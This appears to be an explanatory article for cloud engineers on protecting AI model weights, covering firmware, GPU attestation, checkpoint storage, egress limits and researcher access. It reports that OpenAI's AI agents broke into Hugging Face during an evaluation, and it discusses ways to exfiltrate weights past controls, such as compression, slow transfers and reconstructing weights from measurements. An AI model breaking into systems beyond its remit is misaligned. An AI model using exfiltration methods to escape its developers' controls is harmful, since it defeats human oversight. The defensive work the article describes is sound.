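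The demonstration is good evidence of what an intruder could do from a DPU or BMC, but not of how often one could get that far. The SemiAnalysis audit provides a little evidence on that question, since it found BMC networks open to tenants and at least one exposed DPU. A bare-metal tenant who breaks into the DPU from its own server gains little new ability to tamper with its own model, because it could already change the weights as root. The greater danger is that the tenant leaves altered software on the card and the provider then rents the server to someone else.

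Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells a platform that checks GPUs, servers and BMCs. It says that leading AI cloud providers use the platform. The company joined NVIDIA's start-up programme in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA had also just launched a security platform that includes a hardware-based watchdog called Sentry (Kerravala, 2026, *Nvidia built the AI factory*). Even if the publicity suited both companies, the effect is probably real, because NVIDIA had little reason to help invent a weakness in its own equipment.

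An inference operator can limit how long such a change lasts by regularly restarting each copy of the model from a verified file. This removes altered weights but not altered firmware, so the operator still has to close the management network and check the DPU mode and the IOMMU settings.

### What a GPU can prove about itself

Confidential computing should let a tenant use a server without trusting its administrator, BMC or DPU. The tenant's work runs in a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts. The GPU sets aside a protected region of its own memory, blocks the host from reading it, and exchanges encrypted data with the virtual machine.

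Before sending any work, the tenant needs evidence that the GPU is genuine and in the right state. Gu and colleagues describe how software in the virtual machine, called the verifier, obtains it:

1. The verifier collects five certificates linking a key that NVIDIA burned into the GPU during manufacture to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so that a compromised driver can't substitute another.
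2. It asks NVIDIA's online service whether any of the certificates have been revoked.
3. The GPU supplies a signed report with 64 records, containing hashes of components such as its firmware and settings.
4. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's expected values for that driver and VBIOS version, and compares them with the report.

If everything matches, the tenant knows it is using a real NVIDIA GPU with the firmware and settings NVIDIA expects. The GPU report doesn't show whether the model's weights are the right ones or the training code is trustworthy. It also doesn't cover the server's DPU or network cards, or show that NVIDIA's firmware is free of flaws.

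The process also depends on NVIDIA's online services. A cluster with no internet connection would need an approved local source for the same information. An operator would have to check thousands of GPUs for a large job, and should do so before the job starts and make sure that a brief outage at NVIDIA can't delay every restart.

Gu and colleagues could examine only part of the system because NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, but not of the GPU firmware or the CUDA software through which programs use the GPU. They had to infer much of what the internal processors do from the messages those processors exchange with the driver. NVIDIA also gave inconsistent accounts of which processor performs attestation, naming the Foundation Security Processor in a talk and the Secure Processor in patents.

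The researchers also scanned the GPU's control registers, small storage locations that software uses to configure the chip. With confidential computing on, 99.78 percent of about 4.2 million reads returned zero, so the GPU was hiding nearly all the registers' values from the host. But 1,042 still returned other values. The researchers could not determine what most registers did, and asked NVIDIA to explain why these had to stay visible.

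They found several weaknesses in the parts they could see. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves some of the surrounding information readable. An attacker who controls the host could use that information to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The signals that report when the GPU has finished erasing memory were also unprotected. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA. They could not assess the path that carries weights and user data through CUDA, so they marked its security as unknown.

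These tests used one H100 GPU at a time because the researchers' platform did not support confidential computing across several. The results therefore don't establish how well newer multi-GPU systems work. Confidential computing should still make the October attack much harder, since it blocks the kind of outside access to a virtual machine's memory that the attack used. A developer that needs to keep its provider's staff away from the weights has good reason to use confidential computing where the speed is acceptable, but should also keep the BMC and DPU protections.

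### Patching during a long run

An operator that runs 20 copies of a model on separate servers can update firmware one server at a time and lose only 5 percent of its capacity during each update. A synchronous training job has to stop for the same update.

Training jobs stop often anyway. In 54 days of the Llama 3 run, Meta recorded 466 interruptions. Of these, 419 were unexpected and 47 were planned, for reasons such as firmware upgrades and changes to the configuration or data. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the job still made useful progress more than 90 percent of the time. The average interruption therefore took up less than 17 minutes, including any work the job had to repeat.

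Meta engineers Saranyan Vigraham and Benjamin Leonhardi described the company's maintenance system in 2024. Meta takes a small group of servers out of production, installs all their pending updates, returns them and moves on to the next group. It calls this a maintenance train. Servers running the same job may briefly have different versions of low-level software, which can take hours to install or need a restart. The software in the job's container, including the CUDA library, is always the same on every server.

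Operators could try to avoid planned stops by installing updates whenever the job fails. The three ways of doing this give very different results.

The simplest approach is to update only the server that failed. Even if every unexpected interruption in the Llama 3 run had involved a different server, Meta would have updated only 419 of 2,048 servers in 54 days, or about a fifth. Llama 3 had 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, while the more recent run on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions. At that rate, updating every server this way would take well over a year.

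A team could instead update every server at the next failure. If installing and testing the firmware takes an hour, a 16,384-GPU job loses 16,384 GPU-hours, almost as much as in a planned stop. The team saves only the few minutes that a separate restart would have taken. It also has to do the work whenever the failure happens, perhaps at night, and may lose recent progress that a planned stop would have saved in a checkpoint.

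Swapping groups of servers works better. Engineers update a group of spares in advance. When the job next fails, they put the spares into the job and take out the same number of old servers, which they update before the following failure. The number of spares they need is roughly:

spares = 1 ÷ (interruptions per server per day × days allowed)

At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, finishing the update in two weeks takes 1 ÷ (0.0023 × 14), or about 31 spares. This number doesn't depend on the size of the cluster, because a larger cluster has more servers to update but is also interrupted more often. For a 2,048-server job, 31 spares add 1.5 percent to the server count. Lablup has three spares for its 60 training servers, and 31 would equal about half the cluster.

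The calculation assumes that failures are evenly spaced, which they won't be. With 2,048 servers, failures would be about five hours apart on average, but two might occur within an hour of each other, before the next group is ready. Old and new firmware also have to work together for the whole two weeks, so the team should first run a small job that mixes them. On racks where 72 GPUs share NVLink switches, updating the switches may require taking the whole rack out of service.

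Operators of a large cluster with enough spares can therefore apply routine updates during unplanned restarts. A small cluster is better off with planned stops, which take less time than researchers may fear. One hour out of a 54-day run is 0.08 percent of the time, and an hour every week would be 0.6 percent. The larger risk is that some servers won't start properly afterwards. If 1 percent of 2,048 servers failed to restart, the job would need about 20 replacements at once, so it is wise to try the update on a few servers first, even when the stop is planned.

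Two weeks is too long to wait if attackers are already using a flaw. Before the run begins, the security and training teams should agree on who can order an immediate stop and which kinds of flaw justify one. A flaw that lets a tenant's container take over the host probably justifies a stop. A BMC flaw may not, because the team can close the management network at once and can often update the BMC while the server keeps running. The team should first test the update this way on an idle server of the same model, since the BMC may also control the fans.

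## Checkpoints that move between storage tiers

A cloud engineer needs to protect checkpoints, which are a training job's saved weights and optimizer data, differently from database backups. A database server might write a backup once a day, and people read it only after an accident. A training job may write a checkpoint every hour, and thousands of processes read it at once whenever the job restarts. The damage from theft also differs. Half of a stolen customer database still exposes half the customers. Half of a model's weights are nearly useless, but one complete copy gives a thief the whole product of the training run.

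Jobs read checkpoints too often for some ordinary precautions to be practical. If a security check had added ten minutes to each of the 466 restarts in the Llama 3 run, the GPUs would have stood idle for another 78 hours, or 6 percent of the run. It makes more sense to approve the job once and then let it read its own checkpoints without further checks.

### Sizes and transfer times

A model with a trillion parameters has 2 terabytes (TB) of weights if each takes two bytes. A full checkpoint is larger because it also stores data for the optimizer. One common arrangement keeps 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB in total: two bytes for the weight, four for a more precise copy of it, and eight for two running averages that guide the next update. A thief who only wants to run the model needs only the 2 TB of weights.

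| Speed of the connection | Weights (2 TB) | Full checkpoint (14 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 19 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 13 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 130 days |

A job that saved 14 TB every hour for 54 days would produce about 18,000 TB. Most teams wouldn't pay to store all that, so they delete most checkpoints soon after writing them. This also leaves less data to steal, provided they delete every copy.

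### The copies at each tier

To save a checkpoint, each process usually copies its share from GPU memory to the server's main memory. Training can then continue while a background program writes the data to disk. If 2,048 servers divide a 14 TB checkpoint equally, each handles about 6.8 gigabytes (GB). Some systems also keep a copy in another server's memory, so the job can recover quickly if one server fails.

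The shares then go to local disks, to a parallel file system, or to both in turn. A parallel file system spreads files over many storage servers, but users see one set of folders. Another program later moves selected checkpoints to object storage, which is slower and cheaper, and may copy them to a second region in case of a disaster. For inference, engineers remove the optimizer data, often store each weight in fewer bytes, and send the result to the servers that answer users.

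| Tier | What may stay behind | Who can read it | How to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Weights from the last job | The job; root on the server | Reset the GPU and erase its memory |
| Main memory | Buffers from a crashed job; duplicates on other servers | The job's user; root; an intruder in a badly configured DPU | Clear shared memory and restart; turn off crash dumps, which write memory to disk |
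| Local disks | One server's share of several checkpoints | Root; the next tenant, if nobody erases the disk | Use the drive's erase command or destroy the encryption key |
| Parallel file system | Complete checkpoints and older snapshots | Anyone whose user number has permission; storage administrators | Delete the files and the snapshots |
| Object storage | Old versions; pieces of failed uploads | Any job or person whose role allows it | Delete every version, and set unfinished uploads to expire |
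| Other regions | Complete copies that outlive the original | Whoever has a role there, which may differ from the first region | Delete separately, since replication often ignores deletions |
| Inference servers | A complete model in memory and often on disk | The inference software; root | Erase the local copy when the model leaves the server |

An attacker with one stolen credential can copy a whole model from the parallel file system. If the cluster uses ordinary NFS, it may also accept any user ID that a compromised server sends. Cloud engineers are more familiar with object storage, where their experience with roles, versions and expiry rules applies directly.

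Disks in inference servers deserve more care than disks in training servers because they may hold an entire model, while a training server's disk may hold one 2,048th of a checkpoint. An eight-GPU inference server with 192 GB per GPU has about 1.5 TB of GPU memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model once engineers reduce it to one byte per weight.

Copies also end up outside the planned storage tiers. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. A storage team can at least have the program that saves checkpoints record each copy's location and expiry date. The team can then search for large files that aren't in that record.

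### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights makes work for the storage team, but it also makes them slower to steal. If the connection out of a secure environment is slow enough, a thief needs days to copy a model that the cluster's own network could move in minutes. Anthropic uses egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the places where it keeps weights.

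Anthropic added limits on outgoing traffic late in its planning. In October 2024, it published a long list of intended security controls that included decoy weights to catch intruders and an end to standing access to the real weights, but no such limits. They were in place by May 2025, when Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections with Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as "preliminary" and more experimental than the other measures, which mostly follow established practice.

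The limits slow a theft down and make it easier to notice, because a large transfer stands out against a small allowance. Anthropic says security systems can block the traffic when monitoring detects unusual bandwidth use. The company hoped eventually to make the limits low enough that an intruder who had broken through its other defences would still struggle to get the weights out before being noticed. It also found that setting limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped its security team in other ways.

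Egress limits were one of more than 100 new controls. Others required a second employee to approve access to weights, blocked unapproved programs on company devices, and added reviews and signatures for changes to important code. Together they were meant to protect against criminals, activists, corporate spies and employees without access to systems that process weights, but not against states that specifically target the company or insiders who have such access or can request it. An AI developer that worries about its own researchers therefore can't treat the 2025 controls as a complete model.

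In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still listed egress limits first among ten notable controls, but claimed only that they make attempts to take "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. According to a security blogger's review, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the next report again lists ten controls, including egress limits, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of Anthropic's systems the limits cover. Anthropic also gives no figure for the limit in its descriptions of the control.

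Anthropic has since moved closer to isolating some systems completely. In its 2025 report, it described egress limits as a step towards an air gap, a network with no outside connection. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In an update on 19 October, it reported that it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and that it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments in the near future. It had postponed the physical security to match. In the same update, it added goals for physical security at data centres because it is building more of its own.

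### What a bandwidth limit depends on

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, gives the basic logic. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its network, however clever the attack. To turn that into protection for a model, a developer needs four things to be true:

- The weights are much larger than the amount that can leave unnoticed.
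- Legitimate outgoing traffic fits under the limit.
- The limit covers every way out.
- Somebody, or some automatic system, stops a suspicious transfer in time.

An attacker may be able to compress the weights before copying them out. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a 1.5-billion-parameter model about 16-fold with little loss of ability. The same ratio may not hold for a trillion-parameter model, but it would be unwise to plan on the full 2 TB. At one sixteenth of that size, copying the weights out at 10 megabits per second would take 28 hours instead of 18.5 days.

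Smaller models have the same problem even without compression. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB at two bytes per parameter, and an attacker could copy it out in 80 minutes at 100 megabits per second. Training methods are smaller still, and Thiergart points out that a valuable one may be a couple of lines of code. Egress limits therefore work best for a developer's largest models, while smaller models and training methods need protection that doesn't depend on size.

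The amount of legitimate traffic that crosses the boundary depends on where the developer draws it. A job that writes a 14 TB checkpoint every hour to object storage outside the boundary sends an average of 31 gigabits per second, about 300 times a limit of 100 megabits per second. The boundary therefore has to include the storage as well as the GPUs. A team that discovers this after setting the limit will probably exempt checkpoints, even though they are the traffic that most needs limiting.

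The text sent to users is much smaller. Redwood Research's 2024 blog post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* starts from the rule of thumb that developers train a model on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, or 20 trillion tokens for a trillion-parameter model. If the model later sent users the same number of tokens, at four bytes each, the total would be 80 TB, or 40 times the size of its 2 TB of weights. Over a year, that averages only 20 megabits per second. A thief who controlled all of this traffic could still remove the weights in about nine days, so an upload limit just above normal use gives good but incomplete protection.

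The developer can tighten the limit by compressing the text. Redwood Research proposes running the same weaker model inside and outside the boundary to predict what the stronger model will write, so that only the corrections have to cross. Redwood Research thought this might reduce each token to a tenth of a bit, which would cut the 80 TB to 250 GB, but it was very unsure of the figure. In a LessWrong discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, one reply calls it a core assumption that total output and weights are similar in size. That assumption is weakest for small models that serve a great many users, and for models that produce video or audio.

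Transfers between sites are harder to fit under a limit because developers have legitimate reasons to move complete models. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic offered its main models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A developer that sent 2 TB to each of five sites in turn at 100 megabits per second would need more than nine days for every release. It will want a faster route, which an intruder will also want to use.

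A fast route is safer if it connects two fixed places and is open only when a transfer is due. The sender can encrypt the model so that only the receiving site can decrypt it, and a second person can approve the transfer. The team also knows in advance how much data should cross, so if the model is 2 TB, a meter can cut the connection soon after 2 TB has crossed. Redwood Research suggests carrying the weights on a physical device instead, which removes the fast network route, but somebody then has to guard the small, valuable device and later destroy it. Researchers can often avoid a transfer by working on servers inside the boundary.

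Even with a route like this, the receiving site is inside the boundary, so its staff and systems have to be as trustworthy as the sender's. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online critique, argues that the promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to withstand corporate spies has to cover spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In its 2025 report, Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, such as access approval, audit logs and protection against insiders. This is sensible, but it relies on evidence that the partners themselves have to supply. Confidential computing would reduce that reliance where the hardware supports it.

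Most of the work in metering every exit is finding them all. An internet gateway is the most obvious one, but data can also leave through a link to another region, a backup service, a log collector or the management network. In a public cloud, an intruder might copy a file to a storage account the customer doesn't own. The data would stay inside the provider's network, so a meter at the customer's internet gateway might miss it. Anthropic lists separate rules that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its perimeter, and a cloud engineer can set up similar rules with familiar tools.

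In its own data centre, a developer can split the signal on each outgoing fibre and send it to several independent meters, as Redwood Research suggests, so that an intruder would have to defeat them all. The developer could also use a cable that physically can't carry data quickly, a limit that would hold even after an intruder had taken over every server. A tenant on rented hardware usually can't do either, because the provider runs the switches.

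Network limits don't stop someone from carrying out a disk, and a single drive can hold 2 TB. Redwood Research proposes a building with one entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups and watch one another. It gave upload limits about a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing a thief to defeat physical security, and about a 60 percent chance of at least being a useful line of defence. A commenter on *Text compression can help secure model weights* argues that limits could help even if an enemy seizes the building. If enclosures destroyed the GPUs when opened, slow uploads could allow time to recover the hardware. The commenter calls this the most speculative point in the reply.

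Finally, a limit only buys time, and someone has to use it. The highest safe limit is roughly:

limit = size of the weights ÷ time needed to notice and stop a transfer

In the cautious case, a thief can shrink 2 TB to 125 GB. If the security team might need a three-day weekend to respond, the limit should be below about 4 megabits per second. If an automatic system can cut the connection within an hour, the limit can be as high as 278 megabits per second. A team that can't get permission for a stricter limit may find it easier to shorten its response time.

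A thief might send data slowly enough to avoid triggering an alarm. At 1 megabit per second, the 125 GB would take 11.6 days and the full 2 TB about six months. A limit on transfer speed should therefore come with a weekly or monthly limit on the total data that may leave. The gap between the limit and normal traffic also matters, because a thief can use it undetected. The team also needs to decide beforehand who may cut off paying customers in the middle of the night because traffic looks abnormal.

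### Encryption and keys

Encryption protects copies that a bandwidth limit doesn't, such as a disk that someone carries out of the building. It slows training very little, because the servers share the work. If 2,048 servers split a 14 TB checkpoint, each encrypts 6.8 GB. At 1 GB per second, a cautious assumption for a current server, one CPU core per server would finish in about seven seconds while the GPUs kept training.

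Many drives can encrypt their contents, which helps if someone steals one. But a running server decrypts the data for any program with permission to read the file. If the training job encrypts the checkpoint before sending it to storage, the copies on the file system, in object storage and in other regions stay encrypted.

The usual method is envelope encryption, which cloud engineers will recognise. The job encrypts the checkpoint with a data key. A key management service then encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the service. When a job needs the checkpoint, it sends the encrypted data key to the service. If the job's workload identity has permission, the service decrypts the data key and returns it.

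At this scale, one process per server should fetch the key for the others, as with storage credentials. The software also has to encrypt large files in pieces, because AES-GCM can safely encrypt at most about 69 GB in one operation, far less than a 2 TB file.

Routine key rotation takes little compute because the service re-encrypts only the small data key under a new master key and leaves the 14 TB checkpoint unchanged. If an intruder may have copied the data key, the team has to re-encrypt the whole checkpoint, which won't help if the intruder already has the old encrypted file. In its job advertisement *Data Center Security Engineer*, Anthropic asks for a strategy for both regular and emergency rotation.

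Giving each checkpoint its own data key also solves much of the deletion problem. Once the team destroys every copy of that key, nobody can read the checkpoint in any tier, including forgotten copies. But losing the key by accident also makes the checkpoint permanently unreadable. A team should keep a protected backup of the keys for checkpoints it needs, and practise restoring a job from one.

### Failed and retired disks

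A cluster of 2,048 servers with eight drives each has 16,384 drives. Assuming 1 percent fail each year, technicians will remove about three a week. The manufacturer may want a failed drive back under warranty, and returning it could send part of a model to a repair centre.

Ordinary deletion leaves the data on the drive, and overwriting is unreliable on solid-state drives because their controllers keep spare memory that the server can't reach. Drives normally have a built-in command to erase everything, but a failed drive may not respond to it, even though a specialist could still read its memory chips.

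If the server encrypted the data with a key kept elsewhere, the team can destroy that key even if the drive no longer responds. If the drive encrypted its own data, the key is inside the broken drive and nobody can confirm that it was erased. In that case, it is safer to shred the drive and pay for a replacement, or to buy a warranty that lets the customer keep failed parts.

Anthropic's advertisement is for an engineer who will define states for each disk, such as new, sanitised or non-sensitive, and make sure the company logs every change of state. The job also includes maintaining a chain of custody, which is a record of who had each disk and when. Anthropic asks for at least ten years' experience in storage device security, which few cloud engineers have because their providers have always dealt with broken disks. An engineer without that background can start with a rule that no disk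 leaves the building until two people have checked its serial number against the destruction record.

### Signatures and files that run code

Encryption hides a checkpoint's contents but doesn't by itself prove where the checkpoint came from. To prove that, the saving program can hash each piece and list the hashes in a manifest with the run's name and step number. A separate service checks the job's identity and then signs the manifest. When a process later loads its share, it verifies the signature and checks only the pieces it needs against the manifest, so thousands of processes can do this in parallel.

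The step number stops an intruder from passing off an old checkpoint as the latest one. The signing key should stay off the training servers, where anyone with root could use it to approve altered weights. Even then, a signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since the job saved it. If a faulty chip or a compromised worker had already altered the weights, the service would sign the damaged version.

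The weights can also change in memory after the check, as in Eclypsium's October 2026 demonstration. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether the output of its working inference systems comes from a particular set of weights, which could detect a substitution that a file signature would miss. As part of the project, the company began signing all its internal token traffic and caught one very rare, harmless fault as a result.

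A process should check a checkpoint's signature before loading it, because loading some checkpoints runs code. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, has traditionally saved checkpoints in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call other functions. This lets a malicious file run code with all the permissions of the job that loads it, which may include access to other checkpoints.

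PyTorch's restricted loading mode, which accepts only certain kinds of data, became the default in version 2.6. Earlier versions of the mode had a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that could still let a malicious file run code, so updating matters even for teams that had already turned the mode on. The safetensors format avoids this problem because it stores a list of names, sizes and positions followed by plain numbers, with no instructions to carry out.

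Safetensors easily stores weights, but a full training checkpoint often includes other Python objects, such as the position in the training data. A team can save these separately as plain text or numbers. Files from outside need the most caution, because researchers regularly download open models to compare with their own. One safe routine is to convert every download to safetensors on an isolated machine with no credentials or valuable weights, then sign the result and allow the cluster to load only signed files. Some downloaded models also include Python code, which the conversion doesn't make safe, so someone has to review it or leave it out.

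## Researchers who need broad access

Encryption protects a checkpoint from outsiders, but the researchers who trained the model still need to open it. They also change the training software, install packages and log in to servers, often for reasons they couldn't have predicted a week earlier. This makes it hard to apply least privilege, the rule that a person or program should have only the permissions its task requires, and only while the task lasts.

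The rule works well for a production service because its task rarely changes. A service that resizes photographs reads from one storage bucket, writes to another and sends logs. An engineer can record all its requests for a month, grant the permissions they need and remove the rest. New code arrives through a release, so a reviewer can spot a new need before users depend on it. If the engineer removes a permission the service needs, the service fails with a clear error and the team restores the old settings.

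When a production service fails in a way nobody planned for, many cloud teams give the on-call engineer broad permissions for an hour or two and review what the engineer did afterwards. A researcher's ordinary work is more like handling one of these emergencies than running a service normally. But a service might have two such emergencies a month, while a research group may be debugging something every day. A 20-minute procedure that nobody minds in an emergency can become a burden when researchers have to follow it that often.

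### Diagnosing a failed run

Suppose a training job on 256 servers runs normally for nine days. Then its loss, the measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, rises sharply and stays high. The researcher reads the logs and sees that one server's gradients look unusually large. The researcher opens a shell (a command line) on that server to check its accelerators and finds no errors. Next, the researcher needs to compare the last good checkpoint with the first bad one, but the cluster doesn't have the package required to do this. Finally, the researcher changes the training code to record extra measurements and reruns 500 steps on four servers.

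| Need | What the security team can predict | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Whoever runs a job will read its logs | Very little |
| Shell on a server | The researcher will want one on some server in the job | Which server, and when |
| Checkpoint | The run's owner will need the run's own checkpoints | Whether another team's model will help as a comparison |
| New package | Researchers will want packages from a few public collections | Which packages |
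| Altered code | The job will run code that nobody has reviewed | What the code does |

The security team can give researchers permanent access to their own project's logs, provided the training software doesn't copy licensed or personal text into them. It can cover shell access with a general rule, because the scheduler tracks which servers a job is using and can let the job's owner into them until the job ends. The team can also run an internal copy of the public package repositories and check new packages on a machine with no access to model weights.

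Researchers' need to run altered code is the hardest to limit. A job runs whatever the researcher wrote, using the job's own credentials. If those credentials can read a model's weights, the code can copy the weights anywhere the network allows, so anyone who can submit code to the job can effectively read the weights. Locking down the storage system achieves very little if every researcher can submit jobs under a powerful shared identity. A better rule is to let a job read sensitive weights only if the person submitting it currently has permission to read them.

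### OpenAI's research environment in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) is one of the more detailed public accounts of this problem. OpenAI's research clusters ran on Microsoft Azure, with Kubernetes managing the jobs. The company wanted to protect unreleased weights and methods from theft while giving researchers enough access to be productive.

OpenAI's main tool for managing access was an internal service called AccessManager. A researcher searched for a resource, and GPT-4 suggested a role that would give access to it. OpenAI added the suggestions because people who can't find a narrow role tend to ask for a broad one. A person still had to check that the role was right. AccessManager then sent the request to the approvers named in that resource's policy. Storage that held model weights needed approval from more than one person, and grants for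 sensitive resources expired unless the researcher renewed them.

Several other controls limited what a researcher's code could do once it was running:

- Kubernetes rules restricted each container's privileges and network access.
- The network blocked all outgoing connections except those to approved destinations. Private links to cloud services kept the approved list short.
- Some higher-risk tasks ran under gVisor, which puts an extra layer of software between a container and the host's kernel.
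- Changes to the infrastructure code needed more than one approval, and an automated system enforced the expected configuration, usually several times a day.

OpenAI also allowed exceptions, which it considered vital in some cases, as long as they came with "compensating controls". It gave no examples, but a plausible one would be a researcher who needs a blocked website for a week and uses it from a machine that can't access any model weights.

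A cloud engineer would recognise nearly all of this. But the account comes from the company itself and leaves out what operators of other clusters would most want to know, such as how long approvals took and how many exceptions were open at once. OpenAI had hired an outside firm to try to break in, but did not give the results.

### The changes of August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company then rebuilt parts of its research environment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident. OpenAI had also found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model,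 might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks.

OpenAI began requiring stronger sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted code) for any workload that runs model-written code. The rule also covers software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. New network controls are meant to stop an intruder who takes over one workload or supporting service from using it to reach the internet or other internal networks. The company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges (permissions that people or programs hold all the time). The strictest rules apply to Astra, to models built for cybersecurity and to all other cyber-related work.

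OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had first stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. OpenAI staff said at the Black Hat security conference in early August that the company was slowing its testing while it upgraded security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

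The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. When the company published its account, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to the new environments, with safety and alignment work first in the queue.

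Least privilege for researchers causes only part of these delays, so they don't measure how much it slows work by itself. They also come from sandboxes, network changes and monitoring, and from OpenAI having to add all of this in a hurry to systems already in use. A developer that built these controls into its clusters from the start would probably lose less time.

In 2024, OpenAI described its controls mainly as a way to keep thieves away from weights and methods. By 2026, the controls also had to contain the models it was training. Researchers' permissions affect that containment because an AI agent often works with the permissions of the person or job that started it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training was running without live internet access by November. A researcher whose run fails there can use only the packages and tools inside the environment.

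### Four ways to limit access

| Option | What it does best | Main weakness | Cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-limited access | Reduces how many accounts are worth stealing on a given day | A patient intruder can wait for the next grant | Renewals, and work that stops when a grant expires |
| Two-person approval | Stops one account or employee from acting alone | Busy approvers may agree to everything | Waiting, especially at night |
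| Separate environments | Keeps risky experiments away from valuable weights | Some faults appear only in the protected environment | Moving code and results between environments |
| Tools that hide the weights | Lets people study a model they can't copy | A new question may need a new tool | Less freedom to explore |

**Time-limited access** helps most when people need something only occasionally. If 200 researchers each need a model's weights for two days a month, permanent access lets an attacker reach the weights by stealing any of 200 accounts. With two-day grants, an average of about 13 accounts would have access at any moment. But an intruder who controls one account for a whole month will probably still get a chance to reach the weights.

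*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of protection against increasingly capable attackers. It places temporary privileged access at level 3, which is meant to stop organised criminals and disloyal employees. Level 4, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state-backed groups, requires two people or a team for access to the most sensitive material.

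**Two-person approval** works only if the approver reads the request. If 200 researchers each make two requests a week and ten people can approve them, each approver handles eight a day. If every shell and package also needs approval, bringing each researcher to 20 requests a week, each approver faces 80 a day and will soon stop reading them. This control is better saved for rare events with serious consequences, such as copying a complete set of weights out of its environment.

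**Separate environments** let a researcher work freely with small or public models and follow stricter rules only near the valuable ones. OpenAI's special rules for Astra follow this pattern. The company made a similar arrangement for four outside organisations that began assessing its models and safeguards in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site environment for them. Separation would be less useful for the failed run if the loss rises only on 256 servers with the full model, because the researcher couldn't reproduce the fault in the relaxed environment and would have to debug it in the strict one.

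**Tools that hide the weights** put a service between the researcher and the model. The service runs inside the protected environment and loads the weights, and the researcher asks it to run prompts, fine-tune the model on new data or take a measurement. This is often called API-only access. If a researcher wanted to compare two checkpoints, the service could report how much each block of weights had changed. For a model with 100 layers and ten blocks in each, the report would contain only 1,000 numbers, a few kilobytes drawn from terabytes of data.

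Such a service has to limit what the researcher's code can do, or the code could print the weights. It also has to limit how many measurements it returns. Much of a model consists of tables of weights that turn one list of numbers into another by multiplication, and anyone who sees enough exact inputs and outputs of one table can calculate the table. The outputs needed contain at least as many numbers as the table, so a cap on the total data returned offers some protection, much as an egress limit does for a whole site.

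Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer* is a job advertisement for a team that runs security experiments. The version online in March 2026 listed prototypes in which "even internal research workflows never touch raw model weights". The team would also build a mock research environment with extreme isolation and measure how much the isolation reduced productivity. Its engineers would work alongside the research teams, document where the researchers' work broke down and keep a register of "pain points".

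By June, Anthropic had dropped API-only access from the list and changed the mock environment into a prototype cluster for real training and research. It had also added clusters that exist for only a few hours, so that an intruder loses any foothold when the machines are shut down. The advertisement gives no reason for dropping API-only access. Anthropic tells applicants that its list of projects changes as the team learns, and that they should be comfortable with a success rate of about 30 percent. So API-only access was a serious proposal at one large developer, but the advertisements don't show whether it worked.

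### Why methods are harder to confine than weights

None of the four options does much to stop a researcher from taking knowledge out of the building. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include a new model design, a way of cleaning training data and a trick that makes a finished model run faster.

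Model weights are files that a company can keep entirely on its servers, but a training method may exist as code on a laptop, in a design document and in several people's memories. A thief can steal the code, copy the document or persuade one of those people to describe the method, and a control that prevents one of these does not prevent the others. A thief has more opportunities when more people need the method for their work.

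Many valuable methods are also too small for a bandwidth limit to stop. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a casual conversation at a party could have given away the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most language models.

Someone who steals a model's weights can use that model at once, while someone who steals a method has to supply the computing power, data and engineers but may be able to use it in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year.

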